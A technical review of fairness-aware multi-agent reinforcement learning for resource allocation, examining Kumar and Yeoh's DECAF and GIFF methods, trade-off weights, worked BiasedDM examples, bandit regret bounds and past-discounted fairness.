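DECAF, which Kumar and Yeoh presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, avoids a misaligned fairness signal by recording separate utility and fairness rewards at every step. When recipient 3 of BiasedDM gets the unit, the utility reward is (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0), while the fairness reward depends on how the unit changes the five resource shares. The designer can therefore base utility on the decision maker's payoffs and fairness on resource counts.

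DECAF leaves the central allocator and its integer program unchanged. It changes only the scores that the recipients' estimators send to the program, so that each score combines utility and fairness.

### The fairness reward

The fairness function applies to accumulated shares, but a learner needs a reward at every step. Kumar and Yeoh use the change in the fairness function that an allocation causes:

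ΔF = F(Zₜ₊₁) − F(Zₜ)

Over an episode these changes add up to the final fairness minus the initial fairness. Without discounting, maximising their sum therefore maximises final fairness.

ΔF is a single number for the whole system, but each recipient's estimator needs its own reward. The simplest solution is to give each of the n recipients ΔF/n. But then a recipient that took a unit it should have left gets the same reward as one that went without, so the reward carries little information about whose action affected ΔF.

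Variance allows a more informative split. It already has one term per recipient, so the change in F is also a sum of n terms, and recipient i can receive its own:

rᵢ = (1/n) [ (zᵢ − z̄)² before the step − (zᵢ − z̄)² after it ]

The reward is positive if the recipient's share moved closer to the average. To predict the reward, a recipient needs to know its own share and the average, but not everyone else's shares.

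Suppose after 20 steps of BiasedDM the recipients have 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 units. Their shares are 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, with a variance of 0.001. The next unit could go to recipient 1, who is behind, or to recipient 5, who is ahead and yields the most. The table gives the fairness rewards, multiplied by 10,000 for readability.

| | Recipient 1 gets the unit | Recipient 5 gets the unit |
|---|---|---|
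| Reward to recipient 1 | 4.82 | −1.53 |
| Reward to each of recipients 2, 3 and 4 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Reward to recipient 5 | 2.10 | −9.69 |
| Total (ΔF) | 6.37 | −11.77 |

In the first column, recipient 5 gets a reward for receiving nothing, because its share falls from 5/20 to 5/21. An equal split would give each of the five recipients 1.27, including the three whose shares moved away from the average.

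In BiasedDM, the average share is always 0.2, so each recipient's reward depends only on its own share and on whether it gets the unit. Separate estimators can therefore predict the rewards exactly. In the other environments, the average depends on what everyone receives, and a recipient has to estimate it without knowing the others' current actions.

Other fairness functions need other splits. For maximin, Kumar and Yeoh give more of any improvement to the recipients who were at the minimum. For alpha-fairness and the generalised Gini function, they use the equal split. Under alpha-fairness, some of their models did worse than in the variance experiments, and SOTO was competitive in two environments. They suspect that a better split exists. Kumar adds that supporting arbitrary fairness functions may require learning the split instead of designing it by hand.

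### Three ways to learn the scores

At each step, all three DECAF methods store the recipients' observations, the allocation the program chose, both lists of rewards, and the recipients' next observations. The learner then draws stored steps at random and moves its estimates towards a target, the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next allocation.

Ordinary Q-learning calculates future value as if every recipient takes its best action next, but five recipients can't all have the same unit. DECAF therefore solves the integer program again for the next situation and uses the value of the resulting allocation. The current network provides the scores used to choose this allocation, and an older copy estimates its value, which makes learning more stable.

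| Method | Target for each estimator | Score used to choose allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation | Q: (1 − β)rᵤ + βr_f + γQ(next) | Q |
| Split optimisation | U: rᵤ + γU(next); F: r_f + γF(next) | (1 − β)U + βF |
| Fair-only optimisation | F: r_f + γF(next) | (1 − β)U* + βF |

Here rᵤ is the utility reward, r_f is the fairness reward, and U* is a black-box utility that someone else supplies. F now stands for an estimator of future fairness rewards.

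**Joint optimisation** trains one estimator on the two rewards combined. The estimator learns their combined value but can't separate it into utility and fairness, so each new value of β requires a new training run.

**Split optimisation** trains one estimator on each reward, and neither target contains β as a factor. The designer can change β after training and see how much each estimator contributed to a decision. Training still depends indirectly on β, because both targets use the "next" allocation that the program chooses at the training weight. Both estimators forecast what will happen if later decisions use that weight, and the forecasts may be poor at a very different one. In the Matthew environment, Kumar and Yeoh trained three models at well-spaced weights and used each for the weights nearest to it. Together, the three models closely matched the trade-off curve from training a separate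 model for every weight.

**Fair-only optimisation** trains only the fairness estimator, which never receives the utility reward. The program uses the black-box utility when it chooses an allocation, so the utility also affects the training data. In BiasedDM at a low β, the program would serve recipient 5 at almost every step that wasn't random exploration, and the fairness estimator would have few examples of what happens when shares are nearly equal. At β = 1, the black-box utility has no weight, so it affects neither the decisions nor the data.

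Kumar mentions people's own rankings as one possible source of black-box utilities. But the integer program adds up scores, so someone has to convert the rankings into numbers first. That conversion determines how much utility the program will give up for fairness.

Separate rewards also solve the earlier two-round example, in which serving A and then B earns 20 while the reverse order earns 2. In the first round, serving either recipient changes fairness by the same amount, so the allocator gives the unit to A, whose utility score is 10, rather than to B, whose score is 1. In the second round, both the utility and fairness scores are higher for B. With accurate one-step estimates and any β below 1, the allocator earns 20 and gives each recipient one unit.

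### What raising β guarantees

A designer who turns β up expects fairer allocations. Kumar and Yeoh prove a limited version of this for split optimisation.

Consider a single decision. Let U(A) be the total utility score of allocation A and F(A) its total fairness score. Dividing the objective by 1 − β turns it into U(A) + ηF(A), where η = β/(1 − β) rises with β. Suppose the program chooses A₁ at weight η₁ and A₂ at a larger weight η₂. Each allocation is the best one at its own weight, so

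U(A₁) + η₁F(A₁) ≥ U(A₂) + η₁F(A₂)

U(A₂) + η₂F(A₂) ≥ U(A₁) + η₂F(A₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the utilities and leaves

(η₂ − η₁)(F(A₂) − F(A₁)) ≥ 0

Since η₂ is larger than η₁, F(A₂) can't be smaller than F(A₁). The first line then implies that U(A₂) can't be larger than U(A₁).

Kumar and Yeoh state in their theorem that increasing β "always improves" the one-step fairness gain, but they prove only that the gain never gets worse. The BiasedDM step above, with recipients at 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 units, shows the difference.

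| β | Who gets the unit | Payoff | ΔF × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9955 | Recipient 5 | 1.0 | −11.8 |
| 0.9955 to 0.9985 | Recipient 4 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| Above 0.9985 | Recipient 1 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.99 changes nothing here. The thresholds are so close to 1 because the payoffs are hundreds of times larger than the changes in variance. Recipients 2 and 3 never get the unit, since serving recipient 4 is equally fair and earns more. The last row illustrates a second theorem, that a large enough β always leads to the fairest available allocation.

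Both theorems assume perfect estimates and γ = 0, so each score is exactly the immediate change in utility or fairness. They also compare different weights in the same situation, with the same allocations available. Over a whole episode, a higher β can lead to different situations and a less fair result.

For example, suppose a dispatcher can give driver A a trip now or turn it down. If A takes it, the next trip goes to driver B. If the dispatcher turns it down, the next trip must go to A. Each trip is worth 1, and fairness is minus the variance of the drivers' totals. Giving A the first trip scores (1 − β) − 0.25β and turning it down scores 0, so the dispatcher gives A the trip when β is below 0.8. At β = 0.5, both drivers end with one trip and the variance is 0. At β = 0.9, the dispatcher turns the first trip down to avoid a temporary inequality, and the drivers end with 1 and 0, for a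 variance of 0.25.

A learner with accurate long-term estimates would avoid this mistake. Kumar and Yeoh report that fairness generally improved as β rose in their experiments, where γ was not zero. This is evidence for these environments, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Results in five environments

Kumar and Yeoh trained each method at a range of weights, with five runs per setting. Besides BiasedDM, they used JobAlloc, where every handover of the single job costs an idle step, and their own versions of three of Jiang and Lu's tasks:

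- Job is the job-scheduling task on a grid of 49 squares, where recipients have to move out of each other's way.
- Plant is the manufacturing task. One recipient needs a single resource for each product, while another needs four.
- Matthew is the Matthew effect task with three resources at a time. Four of the ten recipients start out larger.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 units, and each training run took between 30 minutes and two hours on an ordinary processor. The table gives system utility, with the variance in brackets, for one selected weight per method.

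| Environment | Joint | Split | Fair-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedDM | 58.31 (0.0007) | 63.65 (0.0033) | 63.38 (0.0022) |
| JobAlloc | 96.28 (4.44) | 95.81 (2.54) | 96.00 (1.48) |
| Job | 88.43 (25.14) | 88.63 (13.38) | 61.68 (4.59) |
| Plant | 101.72 (6.34) | 99.38 (6.75) | 94.89 (4.99) |
| Matthew | 140.00 (26.95) | 108.10 (1.28) | 85.50 (5.17) |

In BiasedDM, the selected weights were 0.999 for split and 0.9995 for fair-only. Both methods achieved over 3 more utility than FEN and SOTO, which scored about 60, so they evidently used the payoffs. The joint model in the table has β = 1, which removes utility from its reward, so like FEN and SOTO it learned only from who got the resource. It had the lowest variance in the comparison but achieved less utility than equal shares would.

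Kumar and Yeoh conclude from the full curves, which include many weights, that DECAF dominates FEN and SOTO in every environment. In BiasedDM, none of the three models in the table dominates FEN or SOTO, because split and fair-only have higher variances than FEN's 0.0014 and joint has a lower utility.

The frontier for BiasedDM is a stricter standard. Split gained 3.65 in utility over equal shares, but the best possible utility at its variance of 0.0033 is 68.1, a gain of 8.1. Fair-only gained 3.38, but the best possible utility at its variance of 0.0022 is 66.6, a gain of 6.6. The decision maker could also have earned split's utility of 63.65 with a variance of only 0.0007.

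This shortfall probably comes from errors in the estimates and from the adjustments that Kumar and Yeoh made to stabilise learning, such as warm starts. The objective doesn't explain it, because an allocator using β = 0.999 with perfect one-step estimates and a plain record of past units would reach the frontier. It would give the recipients about 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units and earn 70 at a variance of 0.005.

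It is also unclear how they selected the models. They say they chose the weight that maximised 0.1 × utility − 0.9 × variance. In BiasedDM, always serving recipient 5 scores 9.86 by that rule and the split model in the table scores 6.36, so the rule as stated should have favoured a weight near 0. They probably rescaled the variance or selected these models in some other way. The points in the table are still valid results, but they may not be each method's best compromise.

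JobAlloc shows how much a central allocator can help when fairness requires a temporary loss. The best equal outcome is 24 steps at the job for each recipient, or 96 in total. All three methods came within about a point of that total. FEN earned 99.89 with a variance of 1,840, which means one recipient held the job for almost the whole time.

### Where fair-only loses utility

In Job, fair-only earned 27 less than split. Its variance was also lower, but mostly because everyone got less. The worst-off recipient got 13.1 under fair-only and 18.1 under split. Relative to the average payoff, the spread was similar, at about 14% for fair-only and 17% for split.

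Fair-only did worse on both measures in Matthew, with a utility of 85.5 against 108.1 and a variance of 5.17 against 1.28. Its results also varied a lot between runs at intermediate weights.

Kumar and Yeoh think the fixed utility model is the likely reason. They took it from a joint model trained at β = 0, so it had learned from situations that arise when allocations ignore fairness. A large β leads to different situations, where the model's estimates may be wrong. Split avoids this because its utility estimator keeps learning from the allocations the fair policy makes.

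A second mechanism could have the same effect even in familiar situations. A model trained at β = 0 predicts utility as if later allocations will also ignore fairness. In Job, that might mean one recipient keeps the job, so the model would assign little value to another recipient moving closer to it. Under a fair policy that move is valuable, because the second recipient will soon have a turn. Neither mechanism affects BiasedDM much, since an assignment there doesn't change what happens next. This fits the results, in which fair-only came close to split in BiasedDM but fell far behind it in Job and Matthew.

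Kumar and Yeoh recommend split optimisation when the designer can train both estimators, and joint optimisation when the weight is fixed in advance and computing power is limited. Fair-only optimisation is for when the utility is a black box. Its advantage over the other two is that at β = 0 it reproduces the existing utility model's decisions exactly, so an organisation can introduce fairness gradually to a system it already trusts.

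All of these results come from small, handcrafted environments. They also rely on truthful reports, because the allocator treats every score as accurate. If one recipient would gain 2 from a resource but reports 10, it will get the resource over another that would gain 5. BiasedDM doesn't have this problem, since the payoffs belong to the decision maker, but a platform that asks drivers how much they value a trip would. Kumar suggests checking whether recipients attain the values they reported, taxing high reports, or giving each recipient a fixed budget to bid with, but he hasn't tested any of these. Solving the integer program at every step may also take too long in large systems.

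### Fairness without training

Even fair-only optimisation requires a simulator or a lot of experience to train the fairness estimator. GIFF, the framework that Kumar and Yeoh released in 2025 and published at the AAMAS conference in 2026, works with existing Q-values and trains nothing. For each possible action, it calculates how fairness would change if the recipient's accumulated payoff rose by the Q-value of that action:

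ΔFᵢ(a) = F(Z with Q(oᵢ, a) added to zᵢ) − F(Z)

The allocator then uses the score (1 − β)Q + β(ΔF + δC), where C is a correction and δ sets its strength.

JobAlloc shows why GIFF needs the correction, C. Alpha-fairness and the generalised Gini function count any gain for any recipient as an improvement, so the recipient in the job always has a positive fairness gain from staying. Without the correction, it would never leave, even at β = 1. C compares a recipient's fairness gain from an action with the average gain if others took that action, then multiplies the difference by how much the recipient stands to gain from the action. The result is negative for recipients who are already well off. With suitable values of β and δ, which Kumar and Yeoh found by trying many combinations, GIFF came close to the best equal outcome of 96, while simple turn-taking earns 50.

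GIFF adds up the fairness gains of separate actions, although fairness depends on all of them together. Kumar and Yeoh prove that this sum never overstates the true improvement for variance, maximin, alpha-fairness or the generalised Gini function if the Q-values are exact and nobody loses payoff. For variance, the sum understates the improvement by (2/n²) Σ yᵢyⱼ over all pairs of recipients, where n is the number of recipients and yᵢ is recipient i's gain. This shortfall is 0.08 if two of five drivers each gain one trip, and zero if only one recipient gains.

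Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF on two real datasets. In a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, GIFF kept reducing the variance in drivers' trips as β rose. A modified version of an earlier ride-sharing method eventually made that variance higher than with no fairness adjustment. In the other test, GIFF assigned 13,940 households to four kinds of homelessness service, using estimates of each household's chance of becoming homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh divided the households into groups in 38 ways, such as by race or family size. For 90% of these divisions, GIFF could reduce inequality between groups by 60%, measured by the Gini coefficient.

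### Would GIFF be misaligned in BiasedDM?

Kumar and Yeoh didn't test GIFF in BiasedDM. In GIFF's general form, the payoff vector is the sum of past rewards, which in BiasedDM are the decision maker's payoffs. GIFF would then have the problem described in the previous section.

Suppose each recipient has had four units, so the decision maker has earned 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0 from them. With minus the variance as the fairness function, and Q-values equal to the immediate payoffs, the fairness gain from serving recipient i is

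ΔF = 0.4vᵢ(z̄ − zᵢ) − 0.16vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the payoff from recipient i. If the designer records units instead, vᵢ becomes 1 and zᵢ is the number of units so far.

| Next unit goes to | Fairness gain on payoffs | Fairness gain on units |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient 1 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Recipient 2 | 0.10 | −0.16 |
| Recipient 3 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| Recipient 4 | −0.36 | −0.16 |
| Recipient 5 | −0.80 | −0.16 |

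All five recipients have the same number of units, so there is no fairness reason to prefer one of them. GIFF still favours recipient 1 if it measures fairness on payoffs. At β = 1 and without the correction, it would end the episode with about 45, 22, 14, 11 and 8 units for recipients 1 to 5. The decision maker would earn about 43, close to the 43.8 it would earn if payoff totals were exactly equal. If GIFF measures fairness on units instead, the fairness gains are equal, and at any β below 1 the next unit goes to recipient 5.

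GIFF also uses the Q-value as the amount to add, so the designer has to add one unit for every recipient as well as replace the payoff vector. Suppose the vector contains units but the calculation still adds 0.2 for recipient 1 and 1.0 for recipient 5. When five units behind the average, recipient 1 would have a fairness gain of 0.39 and recipient 5 would have a gain of 1.84. The recipients who yield least would get the least help in catching up. The correction C also contains the Q-values, so it would bring the payoffs back in unless the designer changed it too or set δ to 0.

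The framework allows such changes. In the taxi simulation, Kumar and Yeoh counted drivers' payoffs in trips. Their version of the theorem about raising β also holds for any amount the designer chooses to add. GIFF can therefore separate utility from fairness, but its standard formulas do so only when rewards and resources are the same.

### Learning utility from feedback

Fair-only optimisation and GIFF both require the allocator to have a utility estimate before it decides. A housing programme may have no such estimate and learn whether a placement worked only after making it. It then faces a bandit problem, in which it has to try options to learn their value, and each trial of a poor option reduces utility.

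Researchers measure this loss as regret, the total utility lost over T steps compared with the best fair policy that someone who knew the values could have used. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, study goods that arrive one at a time and come in a limited number of types, where the average value of each type to each recipient is unknown. They consider two fairness requirements, both in expected value. Envy-freeness means that no recipient values another's allocation above its own, and proportionality means that each of n recipients gets at least 1/n of the value it would place on having everything. Their algorithm explores for an initial period and then commits to the best policy it has found. It satisfies either requirement with regret of roughly T^(2/3) over T goods.

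*Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (2025) reduces regret, the utility lost while learning, from about T^(2/3) to about √T over T steps for proportionality, as long as each recipient's values are normalised to a common scale. Its algorithm solves two optimisation problems per step, one to guarantee fairness and one to add enough exploration without losing much welfare. For envy-freeness, the paper proves that T^(2/3) remains the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss over a million steps would be 10,000 units of utility at T^(2/3) and 1,000 at √T.

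Other algorithms build fairness into the objective. In *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback* (Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues, 2023), the planner observes only noisy values after each allocation and still approaches the highest possible Nash social welfare. *Keep Everyone Happy* (2024) considers many different items with only a few copies of each, so the learner can't try every item repeatedly. The learner instead predicts values from the features of items and recipients, and uses optimistic estimates so that it doesn't neglect options it knows little about.

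These papers measure both welfare and fairness by what the recipients value. In BiasedDM, the unknown quantity would be the decision maker's payoff, while fairness depends on observable unit counts. That makes the problem easier, because the allocator can always check whether it is being fair. It can even explore fairly by serving the recipients in rotation, which would reveal every payoff in five steps if payoffs were constant.

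Noise makes learning much slower. Suppose each observed payoff varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. To separate recipient 4's average of 0.8 from recipient 5's 1.0 by two standard errors, the allocator needs about 50 observations of each. Collecting them by rotation would take 250 steps, so the allocator would have to retain what it learns across several 100-step episodes.

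### Offering a choice of policies

Sometimes the decision maker can't report payoffs even afterwards, but can pick the best of several possible outcomes. The designer can then train a set of policies in advance and let the decision maker choose one.

Some multi-objective reinforcement learning methods treat objectives, such as utility and fairness, separately during training because the weight (importance) of each is unknown. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes the goal of these methods as a coverage set, which contains at least one optimal policy for every possible choice of weights. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with keeping every policy on the Pareto frontier, which can include policies that no user would choose.

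BiasedDM fits this framework if each of the five objectives is the number of units one recipient gets. System utility is then the sum of these numbers, weighted by the decision maker's unknown payoffs. Without a fairness requirement, the five policies that each always serve a different recipient form a coverage set.

With a limit on the variance, the best shares change continuously with the payoffs, so a complete coverage set would be infinite, but a small set can still be useful. Suppose the limit is 0.0002 and the designer offers five policies, each giving a different recipient 22.8 units and the other four 19.3 each. With BiasedDM's payoffs, the policy that favours recipient 5 earns 61.4, compared with 60 for equal shares and 62 for the best policy within the limit. Choosing among the five policies therefore captures about 70% of the possible gain, and the decision maker only has to know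 which recipient is the most valuable.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) also uses a small set of policies, trained to perform well across a given distribution of preferences.

The approach requires objectives that capture what the decision maker cares about, and unit counts don't do this if payoffs change from step to step. In the two-round example, both orders would look identical on a menu that lists only units. The designer would have to record separate objectives for each recipient in each round, or for each type of trip, before the decision maker could tell the policies apart.

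## Setting the weight, the units and the time window

A designer who gives the learner the right two quantities still has to balance them. In BiasedDM, system utility can reach 100, while the variance of the shares never exceeds 0.16. Fairness therefore has no effect on the best policy at a trade-off weight of 0.5, even though that weight nominally treats the two quantities equally.

### What each weight does in BiasedDM

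The best policy maximises utility minus η times the variance, where η = β/(1 − β), as in the proof about raising β. At β = 0.999, η is 999, so lowering the variance by 0.001 is worth about one unit of utility.

Moving a small share s from one recipient to the next higher one raises utility by 20s, because neighbouring payoffs differ by 0.2 and there are 100 steps. It also changes the variance by (2/5)s times the gap between the two shares. At the best allocation, the gain and the penalty are equal for every pair of neighbours who both receive something, so

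gap between neighbouring shares = 50/η

No gap can be larger than 1, so when η is below 50, the utility gain always exceeds the penalty and recipient 5 gets everything. That covers every β below 50/51, or about 0.980.

| β | Shares of recipients 1 to 5 (%) | Utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.980 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0, 0, 0, 25, 75 | 95 | 0.086 |
| 0.998 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 80 | 0.02 |
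| 0.999 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 70 | 0.005 |
| 0.9995 | 15, 17.5, 20, 22.5, 25 | 65 | 0.00125 |
| 0.9999 | 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5, 21 | 61 | 0.00005 |

A designer who tried β from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 would get the same greedy policy all ten times, and might wrongly conclude that the learner can't learn a policy that shares the resource. Kumar and Yeoh avoided this by searching more of the high values of β in BiasedDM, because the variances there are so small.

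The first improvements in fairness reduce utility only slightly. Between β = 0.98 and β = 0.99, the variance falls by almost half and utility by only 5%. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, the variance also began to fall before utility did.

### How the trained policies compare

The trained policies fall well short of these optimal values. The last column below gives utility minus η times the variance, the quantity each policy should maximise at its own weight. Equal shares score 60 at any weight.

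| Policy | β | Utility | Variance | Utility − η × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.999 | 70 | 0.005 | 65.0 |
| Split optimisation | 0.999 | 63.65 | 0.0033 | 60.4 |
| Best possible | 0.9995 | 65 | 0.00125 | 62.5 |
| Fair-only optimisation | 0.9995 | 63.38 | 0.0022 | 59.0 |

Split optimisation achieved only about 7% of the possible gain over equal shares. Fair-only optimisation scored lower than strict rotation, which needs no training. Both methods added too much variance for the extra utility.

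Small estimation errors are the most likely reason. At β = 0.999, the utility advantage of recipient 5 over recipient 4 contributes only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 to the score. Near the end of a well-balanced episode, the fairness estimates have to differ by about the same amount in the opposite direction. An error of 0.0002 can therefore send the unit to the wrong recipient. Kumar and Yeoh also trained for only 200 episodes in BiasedDM, compared with 1,000 in the other environments.

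Warm starts alone don't explain the low utility. Adding about ten imaginary units makes real differences in shares look smaller, which weakens the fairness penalty. An otherwise perfect learner would then end with a utility of about 72 at β = 0.999, rather than 64.

### The published selection rule

Kumar and Yeoh select models by 0.1 × utility − 0.9 × variance, which is the training objective at β = 0.9. At that weight, the best policy in BiasedDM always serves recipient 5.

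This is why that policy outscores the reported split model by 9.86 to 6.36 in raw units. It also outscores the fair-only model (6.34) and the joint model (5.83).

The same rule works as intended in JobAlloc, where Kumar and Yeoh compute the variance on total rewards instead of shares. If one recipient holds the job for all 100 steps, the variance is 1,875 and the score is about −1,678, compared with 7.3 for the reported split model. A weight of 0.9 therefore rules out a monopoly in JobAlloc, although it selects one in the other environment.

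Kumar and Yeoh multiply the BiasedDM variance by 10,000 in one figure that compares the selected models, but don't say whether they also did so when selecting the models. They add that the actual variances are "all very close to zero". The numbers are small, but a variance of 0.0033 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 units when the average recipient gets 20.

### Choosing comparable units

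Dividing each quantity by its maximum makes β easier to set. With utility divided by 100 and variance by 0.16, setting β = 0.5 gives the recipients 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 units, for a total utility of 76 before scaling. Recipient 5 gets all the units only when β is below about 0.07.

The length of an episode also matters, because utility grows in proportion to the number of steps but the variance of the shares doesn't. If the designer doubles the episode to 200 steps and keeps β at 0.999, recipient 1's best share falls from 10% to zero. If the variance is based on unit counts, a longer episode has the opposite effect, because the variance then grows with the square of the number of steps. Using the average payoff per step and the variance of shares avoids both effects.

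The variance is tiny, but it is better to rescale it than to replace it with the standard deviation. Near equality, the decision maker's best utility rises linearly with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were used, the best policy would therefore jump from exactly equal shares to a utility of 80 as β fell past about 0.993, and no weight would single out a compromise between them. The variance doesn't have this problem.

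### How much of the past should count

Even with a well-chosen weight, the designer has to decide how long the learner should remember an allocation. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three options. Instantaneous fairness considers only the current step. Full memory, which they call perfect recall, adds up everything each recipient has received. Past-discounted fairness also keeps a running total, but shrinks it a little at every step:

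new total = γₚ × old total + current benefit

The past discount factor γₚ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives instantaneous fairness, and setting it to 1 gives full memory. It is separate from γ, which discounts future rewards.

Kumar and Yeoh illustrate the options with Alice and Bob, who divide a cake and a donut at each step. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. An allocator that maximises the smaller benefit at each step always gives Alice the donut, because Bob values the cake more than she does. After ten steps, Alice has a total benefit of 5 and Bob has 3.

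Full memory corrects this imbalance but can overcorrect when someone joins late. Suppose Alice gets the donut for ten steps before Bob arrives. With full memory, the allocator gives Bob the donut for the next 17 steps so that he can catch up, compared with 7 steps when γₚ = 0.9. Kumar and Yeoh argue that Alice shouldn't lose too much for what she received while Bob was absent.

The allocator could also solve that problem without forgetting, by dividing what each recipient got by the number of resources available while that recipient was present. Kumar and Yeoh mention this kind of rate in their DECAF paper. With it, the allocator would treat Bob as a newcomer and still remember that he was passed over last month.

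Kumar and Yeoh support past discounting with psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. The research helps predict which allocations people will accept, but it doesn't establish that an old loss matters less. They also say that full memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is important.

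### Why full memory is hard to learn

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) point out that fairness often depends on history, so a policy needs more than the current situation to act fairly. They also note that fairness may need checking during a process as well as at the end, and they define long-term, anytime, periodic and bounded fairness. A learner can handle this dependence on history if its input includes a record of past allocations.

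Kumar and Yeoh prove that such a record keeps growing under full memory. If a recipient can gain up to u_max per step, its total after steps 0 to t can be anything up to (t + 1)u_max. Dividing this range into intervals of width Δ takes at least (t + 1)u_max/Δ intervals per recipient, so n recipients have at least ((t + 1)u_max/Δ)^n combinations.

Past discounting puts a limit on the total. The benefit from k steps ago has a weight of γₚᵏ, so the total can never exceed

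u_max × (1 + γₚ + γₚ² + …) = u_max/(1 − γₚ)

With u_max = 1 and γₚ = 0.99, a recipient's discounted total benefit cannot exceed 100, however long the system runs. Dividing that range into intervals of width 1 takes 100 intervals per recipient, compared with 10,000 under full memory after 10,000 steps. The effective window, roughly the number of recent steps that count, is also 1/(1 − γₚ). At γₚ = 0.99, a past benefit loses half its weight in 69 steps.

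Shares always lie between 0 and 1, but with full memory the learner also needs the step count, which keeps growing, to predict how an allocation will change them. A recipient with a share of 0.2 moves to 0.27 if it receives the 11th unit but only to 0.208 if it receives the 101st.

The theorem counts possible situations but doesn't measure how hard they are to learn. A neural network can generalise across many of them, so experiments are needed to determine whether the growth in their number matters in practice.

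### The experiment on long episodes

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients and two resources per step. Each recipient's benefit from a resource was a random number between 0 and 1, except for two advantaged recipients, whose benefit was a random number between 0.8 and 1. A central allocator chose one of the 45 possible pairs of recipients at each step. Its reward weighted the change in fairness by 0.9 and the total benefit by 0.1.

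The experiments used episodes of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, with γₚ values of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. Each setting had ten runs of a million training steps. The fairness measure was either maximin or the logarithm of Nash social welfare. Inequality was then measured on the full, undiscounted totals.

The policy without memory was unfair at every episode length. It earned 1.8 per step, the same as always serving the two advantaged recipients. Full memory worked well for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Past-discounted policies kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. The best discount factor depended on the fairness function: 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but 0.99 worked better for maximin.

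These results are good evidence that past discounting speeds up learning, but they don't show that full memory makes learning impossible. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh also report that some of the poorly performing policies seemed to be catching up near the end of training.

When Kumar and Yeoh used average benefits instead of totals, none of the policies learned reliably under maximin with a fairness weight of 0.9. They had to raise the weight to 0.999.

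### Early steps and late steps

With full memory, a unit also changes a share-based measure much more early in an episode than late. If everyone in BiasedDM has an equal share before step t, the next unit raises the variance to 0.16/t². That is 0.0044 at step 6 and 0.000017 at step 96, which is 256 times smaller, while the decision maker's payoffs are the same at both steps.

An allocator that looks only one step ahead therefore becomes less fair over time. At β = 0.999, it gives recipient 1 about 3.6 of the first 20 units and recipient 5 about 4.4. Of the last 20 units, recipient 1 gets 0.4 and recipient 5 gets 7.6. After 100 steps, their totals are 10 and 30, which are the best totals for that weight. In a longer run, the trend would continue, and from about step 1,000 onwards every unit would go to recipient 5.

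Past discounting stops this drift. For shares, Kumar and Yeoh discount both the recipient's units and the number of steps:

units = γₚ × old units + 1 if the recipient gets the unit, or + 0 if not

steps = γₚ × old steps + 1

share = units/steps

With γₚ = 0.99, the discounted number of steps levels off at 100, and a new unit always has a weight of about 1%. The same allocator would then settle at shares of roughly 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

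In BiasedDM, Kumar and Yeoh used γₚ = 0.999, which has little effect over 100 steps, since the first unit still has 91% of its original weight at the end.

### When the training signal differs from the final measure

A learner with past discounting equalises recipients' discounted totals, which may differ from what they actually received. Suppose recipients A and B share four units and the past discount factor γₚ is 0.5.

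| Order | Units received (A, B) | Remembered totals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 2, 2 | 0.375, 1.5 |
| A, A, A, B | 3, 1 | 0.875, 1 |

The first row is perfectly fair by the actual counts, but the remembered totals are much closer in the second. Training on the variance of the remembered totals would therefore favor giving A three units and B one.

The conflict is much smaller when the window is long compared with the episode. With γₚ = 0.999, if A gets the first 50 units and B the next 50, A's remembered total is 95% of B's. But in a run of 10,000 steps with γₚ = 0.99, a unit from 1,000 steps ago has a weight of 0.00004. If a fault kept a driver from getting any trips last month, the learner would gain nothing by making up for it.

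Kumar and Yeoh trained their policies on discounted totals and evaluated them on undiscounted ones, so the low inequality they found holds over the whole episode. Had they evaluated on the discounted totals, each policy would have been measured by a different definition of fairness.

### Fairness on average and fairness in each run

A policy can also be fair on average without being fair in any particular run. Random choice in BiasedDM is an example, while strict rotation is fair both on average and in each run.

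There are two ways to score such policies. The scalarised expected return, F(E[Z]), applies the fairness function to the average outcome. The expected scalarised return, E[F(Z)], applies it to each run and then averages the scores. Random choice and rotation are equally fair by the average outcome, but when each run is scored separately, random choice has a variance of 0.0016 and rotation has none.

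DECAF aims for fairness in each run, because its fairness rewards add up over a single episode. SOTO aims for fairness on average.

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* that fair learning should give more attention to individual runs. In one of their examples, a policy can give two objectives 5 each in every run, or toss a coin between (11, 0) and (0, 11). They score fairness by the product of the two returns. The coin toss has an average outcome of (5.5, 5.5), which scores 30.25, compared with 25 for the even split. But one objective gets nothing in every run of the coin toss, so the average of its per-run scores is 0.

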